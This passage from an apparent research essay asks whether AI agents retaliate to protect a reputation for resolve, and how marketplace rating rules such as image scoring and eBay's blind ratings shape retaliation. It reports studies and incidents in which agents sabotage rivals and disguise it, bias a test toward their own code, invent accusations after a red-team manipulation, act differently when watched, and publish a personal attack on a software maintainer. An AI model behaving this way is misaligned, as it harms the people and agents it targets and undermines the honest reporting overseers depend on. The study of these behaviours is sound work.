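Models may also react to being observed for reasons unrelated to any future dealings with the observer. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among GPT-5.2 agents about whether AI is conscious. The agents' vocabulary became 24 to 25 percent more varied over a debate when they believed people were evaluating them, 22 percent more varied when they believed an automated auditor was, and about 18 percent more varied when they expected researchers to read the debate without evaluating it. A test of retaliation should therefore compare how agents act in front of observers who will deal with them later and observers who never will.

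*SODE* (2026), a framework for measuring the social behavior of language-model agents, already includes much of the design needed to measure concern for a reputation for resolve. Agents choose whether to cooperate after learning either that their choice will change a public score visible to future opponents or that it is anonymous. To measure concern for resolve directly, experimenters could replace this choice with one about whether to retaliate at a loss.

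### How much models give up to punish

Language models can give up a large share of their own points to punish others even when they have no reputation to gain. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents, built on four models, with 1,159 people. In an anonymous game where nobody met the same player twice, one player divided 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points could then reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 points, depending on the round.

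All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more often when the division was less fair and less often when punishing had a higher price. The models' rate of punishment jumped as soon as the division was 16 to 14 and stayed high for worse divisions. At 16 to 14, the player with 14 points is one point short of an equal share, while punishment destroys 16 points. The models also generally responded less to the price than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it had to pay more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to the price than the other two models, but still less than people.

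Some of this punishment came from the procedure. Agents punished more often when they had to report their feelings during the task, and for three of the four models this effect was larger than it was for people. All four models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the warning that asking agents about their feelings can change the result. An agent that gives up $900 over a $150 shortfall may simply be bad at weighing its losses. Experimenters would need to compare its behavior with that in an anonymous dispute to tell how much of the $900 it gave up to protect its reputation.

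The punishers in that game had lost nothing themselves. Chen studied victims, using the small societies in which agents divide points among their peers. For five rounds, two members of an agent's group mistreated it while the rest went along. Afterward, agents on 13 of 15 OpenAI models mostly withdrew, keeping 8 or 9 of the 10 points they could have shared. On 14 models, victims gave the offenders almost nothing. When victims could pay 3 of their 10 points to join another group, 92 to 100 percent did so on 14 models. The agents could not pay to harm the offenders, so it is unclear whether they preferred leaving to revenge.

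Chen's agents did not hold a whole group responsible for one member's conduct, whereas avengers in Montenegro could. If a member cheated on its own, agents gave it nothing, but on 14 of 15 models they treated the rest of its group about as well as before. Victims were less forgiving when the group had tolerated the cheating, and on 12 models they also gave less to members who had not taken part. If commercial agents behave similarly, a supplier's sister companies may escape blame for its late delivery as long as they don't seem to approve of it.

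Chen also tested ways to repair the relationship. A public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group restored the victim's attachment to the group more than an apology or the return of the points. On GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, favoritism toward the group was eventually 9.3 points after a reprimand, compared with 6.9 when the offenders returned the points, 6.1 when they apologized and 2.3 when nobody did anything. On the stronger models, the victim still gave the offenders almost nothing. As in Brown's experiment with people, onlookers' statements changed the injured party's behavior without undoing the injury.

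### Turning down acceptable terms

Bargaining experiments are more likely to show whether models treat a concession as a loss of standing. They are also closer to current business practice. Walmart, for example, began using an automated system in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations. The researchers rated each agent's instructions for dominance and for warmth, which meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs.

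Warm agents reached agreement more often. They also earned more in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more.

Reputation could change which approach earns more. In an invented example, a warm agent that reaches a deal in 90 percent of its negotiations and gains $100 from each deal averages $90 per negotiation. A tough agent that reaches a deal in 70 percent and gains $120 from each averages $84. If the tough agent's reputation led later counterparts to offer it another $10 per deal, its average would rise to $91. The competition could not detect such a benefit, because an agent's conduct in one negotiation had no effect on the next.

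*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in repeated negotiations where past conduct could affect later rounds. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues, such as budget and location, and a deal needed four votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents privately rated one another's trustworthiness from 0 to 1, and they carried only these ratings into the next one. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

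By the fifth negotiation, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest rating in at least 82 percent of assessments. Knowing whom to distrust did not reliably help them reach agreement, but it helped most when the instructions also explained how to use the ratings in proposals and votes. In groups with one hard bargainer, Grok agents reached agreement 45.5 percent of the time without ratings, 55.5 percent with this advice and random ratings, and up to 68.5 percent with the advice and actual ratings.

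Many negotiations still failed, although each had at least one deal that met every honest agent's minimum terms and could have passed without the saboteur. Even when an offer met their minimum, agents accepted it only 46 to 58 percent of the time from a proposer they trusted, and 19 to 42 percent of the time from one they distrusted. (The ranges cover both models and several ways of forming the ratings.)

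The agents' written reasoning suggests ordinary motives for refusing acceptable terms from a distrusted party, though such refusals resemble honor-like escalation. Some agents doubted the proposer's good faith. Others expected the deal to fail whatever they did, or hoped for a better one, and one agent in round 8 of 15 called it "way too early to settle". Most of the distrusted proposals came from the saboteur, whose offers may have been worse even when they met the minimum. The hard bargainers were also told to hold out for more than their minimum. An agent could refuse for any of these reasons without worrying about how accepting would look.

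A reputation for resolve sometimes damaged an honest agent's reputation for cooperation. When Gemini agents rated one another using fixed criteria that penalized rejecting widely supported proposals, most of the low-trust proposals they voted on came from honest agents, mainly the hard bargainers. To test whether agents also refuse terms to protect their standing, an experimenter could present the same deal to some agents as a joint proposal and to others as a demand they must give in to.

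### Attacking first

In some games, models attack before anyone has harmed them. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, adding a third player and announcing a fixed end made war more common. Each agent chose in every period whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a passive opponent and worst by staying passive while the other attacked. Peace was better for both than attacking each other. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games in every condition.

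| Condition | Games ending in attack | Attacks in the first period | Attacks by more than one agent at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown end | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Three agents | 65 of 80 (81%) | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Known end after ten periods | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

The first attack ended the game, so no agent could retaliate, and almost all attacks came before an agent had any history to respond to. GPT-5's stated reason for attacking in the first period was that doing so guaranteed it would avoid the worst outcome, which is a reason to strike first rather than to defend a reputation. The third agent could attack too, so its effect is not that of an audience. A better test would use a third agent that could only watch and would later play against one of the others.

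When agents could exchange messages, first-period attacks fell from 51 to 33, even though neither agent could read the other's messages until later periods. Reading reassuring messages therefore cannot explain the drop. The agents may have held back because they expected to be able to coordinate later, or because they were writing public promises of peace and acted consistently with them. In either case, the prospect of an exchange that both could read made them less aggressive, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were protecting a reputation for resolve.

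Across all conditions, 96 percent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 32.5 percent of Claude Sonnet's. Sonnet never went to war in the two-agent games with an unknown end, with or without messages, but it did in every game with a known end.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* describes a longer conflict, in which 20 agents running on GPT-5 Mini competed for up to 40 turns. Each agent built industrial and military capacity, which gradually used up a shared environment, and all the agents lost if the environment ran out. An agent with a larger army than its neighbor could attack and take some of the neighbor's industry.

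When agents could see their neighbors' resources, attacks almost tripled, but the environment lasted longer. In the animal contests discussed earlier, observers that learned a rival was strong avoided fighting it. The agents in this game could also see who was weak, and a successful attack was profitable.

Letting agents announce whom they planned to attack reduced the share of games that ended in environmental collapse from 40 percent to 7 percent. But attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per game, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 percent to 35 percent.

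The researchers then gave agents a summary of how often each neighbor had done what it announced. Collapses fell from 13 percent of games to none, and more agents survived, but the amount of fighting barely changed. An agent that announced an attack and carried it out counted as truthful, so the summary could have supported a reputation for resolve as easily as one for cooperation. The lack of a surge in fighting is therefore mild evidence against the hypothesis. The study does not separate retaliatory attacks from attacks for profit, so a change in retaliation could have gone unnoticed.

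### Models that did not hit back

The most direct evidence against a general tendency to retaliate comes from a public goods game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of the open model family Qwen 2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Four agents played for ten rounds. After each round, an agent could spend tokens to punish the others, and each token spent removed three from the punished agent.

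Teo found little or no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. The six correlations ranged from −0.13 to +0.12, and four were within 0.04 of zero. In Nikiforakis's experiment with humans, by contrast, players retaliated for about a quarter of all punishments.

Some of the models punished the most generous contributors, which in human groups is often revenge by free riders. But the 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models did this in the first round, before anyone had punished them. An observer who saw only the later rounds could have mistaken this for a feud. Other models behaved differently. The 7-billion model punished low contributors at first and generous ones later, and the largest model mostly punished low contributors.

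These results count against the idea that retaliation is a fixed trait of language models, but the agents had little chance to retaliate under this design. Punishment was anonymous, so an agent could not tell who had punished it or build a reputation by retaliating. The agents may not even have known they had been punished, in which case they had no reason to retaliate. The punishment prompt that Teo reproduces lists what each member contributed but not any tokens the agent lost to earlier punishment, and the sample histories show earnings that depend on contributions alone.

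Replies the software could not read also counted as zero punishment. Teo thinks this had little effect on the correlations, though random zeros would tend to weaken them. A fairer test would tell each agent who had punished it and by how much. It could build on *CoopEval* (2026), which records how models respond to a partner's previous move in games with repetition and reputation.

Language models do not always retaliate, even when they can identify their opponents. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which both agents could see every earlier move. They trained a program to recognize four standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, which retaliates, and unconditional cooperation, which never does. The strategies it identified varied with the model and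 the language of the game, English or Vietnamese, and language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

### Copying, wording and model size

A model tested in a famous experiment may have learned in training how people behaved in it. The original study of punishment and trust appeared in *Nature* in 2016, so GPT-4o had probably learned about it. Cross and colleagues present the comparison of public and private punishment as a new prediction about people, but earlier studies had already found that people behave more generously when others watch. An agent could reproduce that pattern without concern for its own future. Chen cites a critique that researchers cannot distinguish behavior that emerges among agents from behavior that models have memorized.

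The wars in games with a known end may have a similar explanation. Game theory textbooks teach the backward reasoning that Selten applied to the chain store, and Gemini named this method and worked through it step by step before attacking. Teo's largest model seemed to recognize the type of game without working through it. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, but telling it that a round was the last usually made no difference. Experimenters could separate reasoning from recall by disguising a familiar game or changing its payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong.

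Small models are an unreliable guide to large ones. They may fail to retaliate because they cannot keep track of who did what, or retaliate because they misread the situation. In Chen's study, rewriting the instructions in plain prose reduced the effect of past play on GPT-4.1 Mini from 3.8 points to about zero, whereas nine stronger models showed a clear effect with every wording. A finding from one small model and one prompt is therefore weak evidence about commercial agents.

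Chen also found that models took sides much more readily when they lost nothing by doing so. In one test, more than half of the replies gave everything to one side when the agent had to give all its points away, but none did when the agent could keep points for itself. Experiments in which models can threaten or punish without losing anything may exaggerate how often they would do so if it cost their owners money.

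Models differed in whether their agents would accept a small loss of one point to publicly disown a group member that had cheated. Nearly all agents did so on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, as did every agent on Claude Haiku 4.5. Only 12 percent did so on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and none did on Claude Opus 5.5.

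## AI agents sharing codebases and forums

An agent with its own computer can harm other agents in more ways than an agent in a bargaining game or simulated crisis, where experimenters usually limit the options. It can lock another agent out of a machine, shut down its programs or publish an accusation against it. Companies and hobbyists now run such agents in shared codebases and on shared forums, where some of the agents have come into conflict.

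### Three agents and one program

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* gives the fullest account of such a conflict. It describes an experiment that Anthropic based on behavior it had seen in real use. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model each had a virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a Python program, and each copy had instructions to rewrite it in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

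An agent could start a conflict without attacking anyone, because putting its own version into service displaced another agent's work. To the other agent, this looked much like deliberate obstruction, and every model in the experiment quickly assumed that it was. The agents then used increasingly aggressive methods to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' software. Some disguised these programs as harmless, or as the work of another agent.

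Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. The fourth group was episodes that never settled.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 percent) ended in a truce.

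That figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly. One Mythos Preview agent recognized that locking the others out might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless struggle that would leave the program unusable.

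Truces became possible when agents recognized that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. In many of these episodes, they left written apologies in shared files or in the notes attached to code changes. They removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly". An agent that saw every concession as a loss of standing probably would not have volunteered that admission.

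In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to compare the performance of the versions and keep the winner. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust version won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. The contest ended the fighting, but the Rust agent had tried to bias the test in its own favor. An outside arbitrator could at least have chosen the test.

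### What reputation would have to add

Protecting a reputation for resolve does not explain this sabotage well. The agents had no ratings or lasting names to protect, and no future partners would hear how they had behaved. The disguises are even stronger evidence, because retaliation can make an agent feared only if others know who retaliated. An agent that hides its sabotage, or makes it look like someone else's, gives up that benefit. Locking a rival out doesn't depend on fear either, since the rival can no longer interfere.

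Incompatible goals and a wrong guess about intent can therefore be enough to cause escalation, much as a simple error of perception was enough when people took turns pressing on each other's fingers. The experiment does not show how much each cause contributed. Anthropic could find out by telling some agents at the start that the others have different instructions. If they still sabotaged one another, the incompatible goals would be the main cause.

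While the agents were negotiating a settlement, the Rust agent did worry about how its proposal would look, but it wanted to seem fair, which is part of a reputation for cooperation.

Anderson suggests that reinforcement learning may make agents overeager, so that small mistakes in their instructions lead to surprising conflicts. He also describes how agents may learn to claim credit deceptively or hide their work from one another if developers reward each one according to how much it seems to have contributed to a shared task. Such training could lead agents to protect their reputation with the grader, even if no customer or rival ever saw them.

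Agents can also do harm when their goals do not conflict. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models as agents that needed information from one another. Agents lost nothing by sending it, and all had instructions to maximize the group's revenue, yet some of the models withheld it. In another Anthropic experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and flooded it with requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. An agent affected by either behavior could easily mistake it for hostility and start a quarrel.

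To attribute escalation to reputation protection, a study must find more escalation than other causes produce alone. Anthropic could test this by telling the agents in half the episodes that others will read a record of the dispute before dealing with them.

Mythos 5 would be a good model to test because it almost always reached a truce. If the number of truces fell from 118 to 108 out of 120 with an audience, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.6 would be less suitable because so many of its episodes already ended badly. The researchers would also have to measure how much sabotage occurred before each settlement, because an audience might make agents fight harder without changing how the fight ended.

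### Forums where agents vote

Agents have a reputation to protect on some shared platforms. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models and woke every few minutes to post on a forum, send messages, trade goods or transfer money. They could vote one another's contributions up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. They had weeks of shared history by the time of the tests.

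To ruin one agent's reputation, the testers manipulated a second agent into posting a false claim that the first was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented supporting details, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

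This shows that agents will join an attack on another agent's standing, and that an agent can lose standing by objecting. Both could discourage restraint in a real dispute. If the café agent's complaint drew similar support, a buyer that defended the distributor might lose votes. But the agents on Microsoft's platform were not retaliating, because the target had done nothing to them and the testers had started the campaign. Microsoft Research also reports no reprisal by the target, so the test provides no evidence that agents retaliate to protect a score.

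More encouragingly, one agent on the platform wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Norms can evidently spread among agents without any change to their models. A norm of settling disputes quietly could presumably spread the same way, and so could a norm of answering every insult.

A much larger forum, Moltbook, opened to AI agents in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes it as similar to Reddit, with votes and a "karma" reputation system. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of its agents for a month. They posted more after their posts received many upvotes, which suggests that they responded to social rewards. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, but the agents rarely escalated a quarrel with another agent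 and usually stopped engaging instead.

Moltbook had provocation, an audience and a public score, so a general tendency toward honor-like escalation should have been visible there. Its absence is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a feud requires two parties that keep responding to each other, and most Moltbook agents barely did so. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of activity by 27,269 agents and found that only 4.1 percent of interaction was reciprocal and 88.8 percent of comments were shallow.

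An agent also loses almost nothing by leaving an argument on a forum, whereas the café agent cannot ignore a supplier that has its money. Some of the participants may have been people. The software developer Scott Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of Moltbook's activity.

### An attack on a software maintainer

Shambaugh had a particular reason to follow this research, because in February 2026 an agent published an attack on him after he rejected its code. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model tools, a memory and a schedule. It proposed a change to matplotlib that, by its own measurement, made one operation 36 percent faster. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about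 the incident, Shambaugh explains that he closed the proposal because the project required a human to be involved in any new code and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners.

The agent's own account, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), describes how it then searched Shambaugh's record and found that the project had accepted a 25 percent speed improvement from him. It published a post accusing him of hypocrisy and linked to it from the closed proposal. The programmer Willison reproduces the accompanying comment, in which the agent told Shambaugh that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. The agent headed this part of its account "Counterattack". It listed "Fight back" and the value of a permanent public record among its lessons, and planned to document future incidents. It later published an apology.

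The post was retaliation in the sense used here, because the agent tried to harm someone in response to what it described as discrimination. It also sought an audience. But the case is much weaker evidence of honor-like escalation. Writing a post took the agent little effort, so it is hard to argue that it gave up more than it had lost. Nobody knows whether the agent would have responded more mildly in private. It apologized within the same three days of activity, which does not suggest that it was unwilling to back down, although its operator may have prompted the change of tone.

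The agent had little reputation to defend, since Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) reports that the agent's account was created only ten days before the incident. A newcomer may have more to gain from seeming tough, as Dafoe argued about new leaders, but one agent cannot confirm that pattern.

Shambaugh believes that the agent wrote the post to shame him into accepting its code. If so, it might have had no interest in deterring future rejections. An agent can apply this kind of pressure without having a grievance. Anderson reports that during a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of another open-source project as part of an attempted attack on the project's software.

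The agent may also have been following its instructions. Its operator later anonymously released the file that defined its personality, which Shambaugh reprints. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included a warning not to let people or AI bully it and the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator had also told it to blog frequently about its work. An agent that followed these instructions literally might publish an attack without considering what other maintainers would learn from it. The leaders' descriptions in Payne's nuclear tournament raise the same possibility.

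OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added to this agent's file. If the agent added the line after an earlier dispute, its memory had made it more combative without any further training. If the operator wrote it, the attack was closer to a predictable result of careless instructions.

It is also uncertain how much a human directed the attack. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and reported sending only short messages, such as one telling the agent to respond to comments without asking. According to activity data Shambaugh collected, the agent published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work. He also argues that the research and writing happened too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. He estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted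 without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an agent.

These are reasonable guesses, but the evidence that no human wrote the attack is stronger than the evidence that no human prompted it. A person could have started the attack with one sentence, and nobody has released logs of the operator's messages. *Agents of Chaos*, another study of OpenClaw agents, gives some reason to doubt that the agent acted unprompted. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty researchers try to provoke failures in such agents over two weeks. The agents rarely took the initiative and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. However, Rathbun's operator claimed to have told the agent to set its own reminders and handle replies itself, which may have made it less reluctant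 to act alone.

Shapira and colleagues note that a single case can show that a failure is possible, but even a collection of cases does not show how often it happens. They use words such as "believed" only as shorthand for what an agent did or reported. The same caution applies to "Counterattack", a word the model produced, which does not establish its motive. The incident shows that a deployed agent can publish a personal attack after a rejection. To learn why, researchers would have to give agents the same file and the same rejection many times. They could remove the line about not standing down in some runs and make the blog private in others.

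The attack won the agent some support but did not get its code accepted. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth adding anyway. After the criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The agent had written a note about fighting back, but Shambaugh knew of no further attacks before its account went inactive.

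Future models may still learn from the episode. Anderson expects that later training data will almost certainly include accounts of another incident, in which OpenAI agents worked together to break into a company's systems. It will probably also include accounts of the attack on Shambaugh, the agent's advice to fight back, its apology and the public's reaction.

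## Rules for what a reputation system records

An agent can gain a reputation for resolve only if others learn how it has responded to past injuries. On a marketplace, they often learn this from a score or a public record. The operator decides which acts change the score, who may report them, when a report appears and how long it lasts. Changing these rules may be the easiest way to reduce retaliation, because it does not require changing the agents. But a rule that discourages retaliation can also discourage honest complaints or make victims easier to exploit.

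### Judging a victim who hits back

Suppose agent A harms agent B, B punishes A, and agent C then has to judge B. In the coffee dispute, A is the distributor's agent, which delivered late. B is the café agent, which withheld a payment, and C is another supplier's agent.

Under image scoring, every harmful act, even a justified one, lowers an agent's score, so A loses reputation for the late delivery and B loses it for the unpaid invoice. C sees B's poor score and refuses to sell to it. This lowers C's score too, although C was only avoiding a customer that seemed unreliable. B would have kept its good score if it had accepted the loss.

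Under a standing rule, an agent's reputation also depends on the reputation of the agent it acts on. A loses its good standing because it harmed an agent in good standing. B keeps its good standing, and C sells to it as usual, because the agent B harmed was in bad standing.

Image scoring is easier to run because the operator only has to record the act. It gives B a reason not to retaliate, but this weakens deterrence because A can expect fewer of its victims to retaliate. It also may not stop retaliation that benefits the retaliating agent immediately. The agents that Anastassacos and colleagues trained learned to defect against defectors, although their record treated defection the same way whatever the reason for it.

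Peña, Garcia and Handfield (October 2026) examined a much larger set of rules in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. They combined 16 strategies with 65,536 rules for assigning a good or bad reputation, which gave 1,048,576 "moral systems". In their model, two players meet at random and each cooperates or defects. An observer then gives each player a new reputation, which everyone learns. The researchers calculated how much cooperation each system produced and the share of games in which no other strategy could invade it.

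A group of 1,024 systems did far better than the rest. In all of them, a player in good standing cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones, and the rule gives a good reputation to exactly those players who follow the strategy. Image scoring doesn't meet the second condition because it penalizes players for refusing to cooperate with cheats.

In a version of the model where mistakes are very rare, only 256 of these systems were stable in every type of game. They require a player in bad standing to cooperate with everyone until it regains its reputation. In the coffee dispute, the distributor's agent would accept that the payment was withheld and deliver the next order on time. That would restore its standing and remove the café agent's excuse to punish it further, so the quarrel would end after one reprisal.

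This contrition can also be profitable. Suppose that two players in bad standing meet. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each, while a player that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player that cooperates receives 3, regains its standing, and receives 3 again in the next round, for a total of 6. A player that defects receives 5 but stays in bad standing. It must then cooperate with a partner that punishes it, which pays 0, so it ends up with 5. (The payoffs are an illustration of the paper's argument.)

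Another 256 of the successful systems work in the opposite way. A player in bad standing regains good standing by defecting against everyone. Peña and colleagues call this strategy "petulant" and compare it to honor cultures, in which people regain respect through aggression instead of apology, though the comparison is loose because players in the model cannot single out whoever wronged them. These systems are often stable. In the simplest game, where the helper loses c and the recipient gains b, the paper's condition implies that they are stable if b is more than twice c. Agents that write their own ratings could therefore settle on a rule that rewards aggression, and the marketplace might function well enough that nobody notices.

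All 1,024 systems also penalize a player in good standing for cooperating with a bad one. Under such a rule, C would lose standing by continuing to sell to A, so a quarrel between two agents would draw in their trading partners. A milder standing rule lets C deal with both. Players who always cooperate can invade it in some games, because it never penalizes them for helping cheats, but it remained stable in every prisoner's dilemma the researchers considered. That vulnerability seems acceptable for an operator trying to contain quarrels.

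### When the parties disagree about who began

Peña and colleagues assume that everyone shares one opinion of each player. Observers of a real dispute may have seen different parts of it. For example, some agents may know about the late coffee delivery, while others first hear of the dispute when they read the café agent's bad rating.

| Act | Image scoring | Standing rule, starting from the delivery | Standing rule, starting from the rating |
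|---|---|---|---|
| The distributor delivers late | Distributor loses standing | Distributor loses standing | Unknown to these observers |
| The café agent posts a bad rating and withholds payment | Café agent loses standing | Café agent keeps its standing | Café agent loses standing |
| The distributor cancels the next order | Distributor stays in bad standing | Distributor stays in bad standing | Distributor keeps its standing |
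| The café agent withholds another payment | Café agent stays in bad standing | Café agent keeps its standing | Café agent stays in bad standing |

If each party treats the other's offense as the first, each can retaliate indefinitely and still consider itself in good standing. Neither makes amends, because each thinks the other should. A standing rule can therefore sustain a feud that image scoring would have discouraged from the first reprisal. The disagreement can also spread, because an observer that punishes one party will look like an unprovoked attacker to anyone who knows of an earlier offense against that party.

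Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, discusses the same difficulty, known as the "punishment dilemma". When people form private opinions and do not gossip, they cannot agree whether a defection was exploitation or punishment. In Pires' model, people who punish only defectors end up with reputations close to those of people who always defect. Artificial agents that also punish only defectors can help, partly because they interact with more people and so give observers more evidence. Pires also cites research finding that people judge machines mainly by their actions and other people by their intentions. If so, human supervisors may apply something close to image scoring to an AI agent, even if it had a good reason to defect.

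An operator could reduce these disagreements by recording the original transaction, including the delivery time and the amount lost, as well as the ratings. An agreed count of killings served the same purpose for Montenegrin clans. But the operator would have to collect information that companies may prefer to keep private, and the records would not settle every dispute. The two coffee companies might agree that the delivery was two days late and still disagree about whether the $250 credit had made up for it.

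### Retaliatory ratings on eBay

Online marketplaces have dealt with retaliation between human traders for decades. The best-documented case is eBay, which Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels studied while advising the company on a new rating system (*Engineering Trust*, 2013). Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating. Buyers took most of the risk because they paid before the seller shipped anything. But about 65 percent of traders both bought and sold, so a bad rating as a buyer could harm their later sales.

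The researchers analyzed about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect agreement), the match between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. When both left a problematic rating (negative, neutral or later withdrawn), the seller had rated second more than 85 percent of the time. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer's rating had been negative, but took about three days if it had been positive.

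Sellers had several reasons to retaliate, and the data cannot separate them. Some were probably angry. Others may have wanted something to bargain with, because eBay would remove ratings if both parties agreed to withdraw them. Retaliation could also deter complaints, since future buyers could see it in the seller's history. Sellers who retaliated for this last reason were protecting a reputation for resolve, which would have been profitable for exactly the sellers who deserved complaints.

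Buyers behaved as if they expected retaliation. In more than 70 percent of cases where only the buyer left a problematic rating, the buyer had waited for the seller to rate first. Many other dissatisfied buyers probably said nothing. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 percent of transactions, but only 1.4 percent of buyers' ratings in one American sample were problematic.

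The researchers considered two remedies. A blind system would hide both ratings until both parties had submitted them or the deadline had passed. A one-sided system would keep the existing ratings but let buyers add a detailed score that the seller could not see before rating the buyer. To compare them, the researchers had 192 students trade in a laboratory market for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver. Payment was automatic, so buyers could not cheat and sellers had no honest reason to rate them negatively.

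| Result | Immediate two-way ratings | Blind ratings | Added one-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Match between the two-way ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Change in the total gains from trade | Baseline | +16%, possibly chance | +27% |

Buyers judged mediocre quality more harshly under both remedies, the added score and blind ratings. With the added score, the two-way ratings still matched closely because sellers could still retaliate against those, but buyers could give their real opinion in the added score. Blind ratings matched less closely, but traders also left many fewer of them. Traders had often left a positive rating to encourage one in return, and blind ratings remove that incentive.

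The experiment is weaker evidence about reputations for resolve. As Bolton and colleagues acknowledge, later buyers could not see who had retaliated, so no student could become known for it. The students must have retaliated for other reasons. On eBay, where retaliation was visible, traders may also have retaliated to deter complaints. An operator could weaken that motive by hiding the ratings each agent has given, but buyers would then find it harder to recognize habitual retaliators and discount their ratings.

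Evidence from other marketplaces is similar but harder to interpret. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched to blind ratings in 2005. Agreement between the two parties' ratings then fell from 0.62 to 0.21, and programmers received fewer ratings. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, which hid ratings for 21 days, 18.7 percent of buyers' ratings were problematic, far more than on eBay's American and German sites. Differences in postal services or trading customs could explain part of that gap. Amazon's German site published only buyers' ratings, and buyers rated about 40 percent of purchases, roughly half the rate on eBay.

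eBay chose the added one-sided score. One-sided systems protect buyers who complain, but they give sellers no way to warn one another about dishonest buyers. Some eBay sellers reported that buyers had used the threat of a bad rating to blackmail them. In the coffee dispute, the distributor's agent could not have reported the unpaid invoice, and might have cancelled the next order because it had no other way to respond.

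### Revealing both reviews at once on Airbnb

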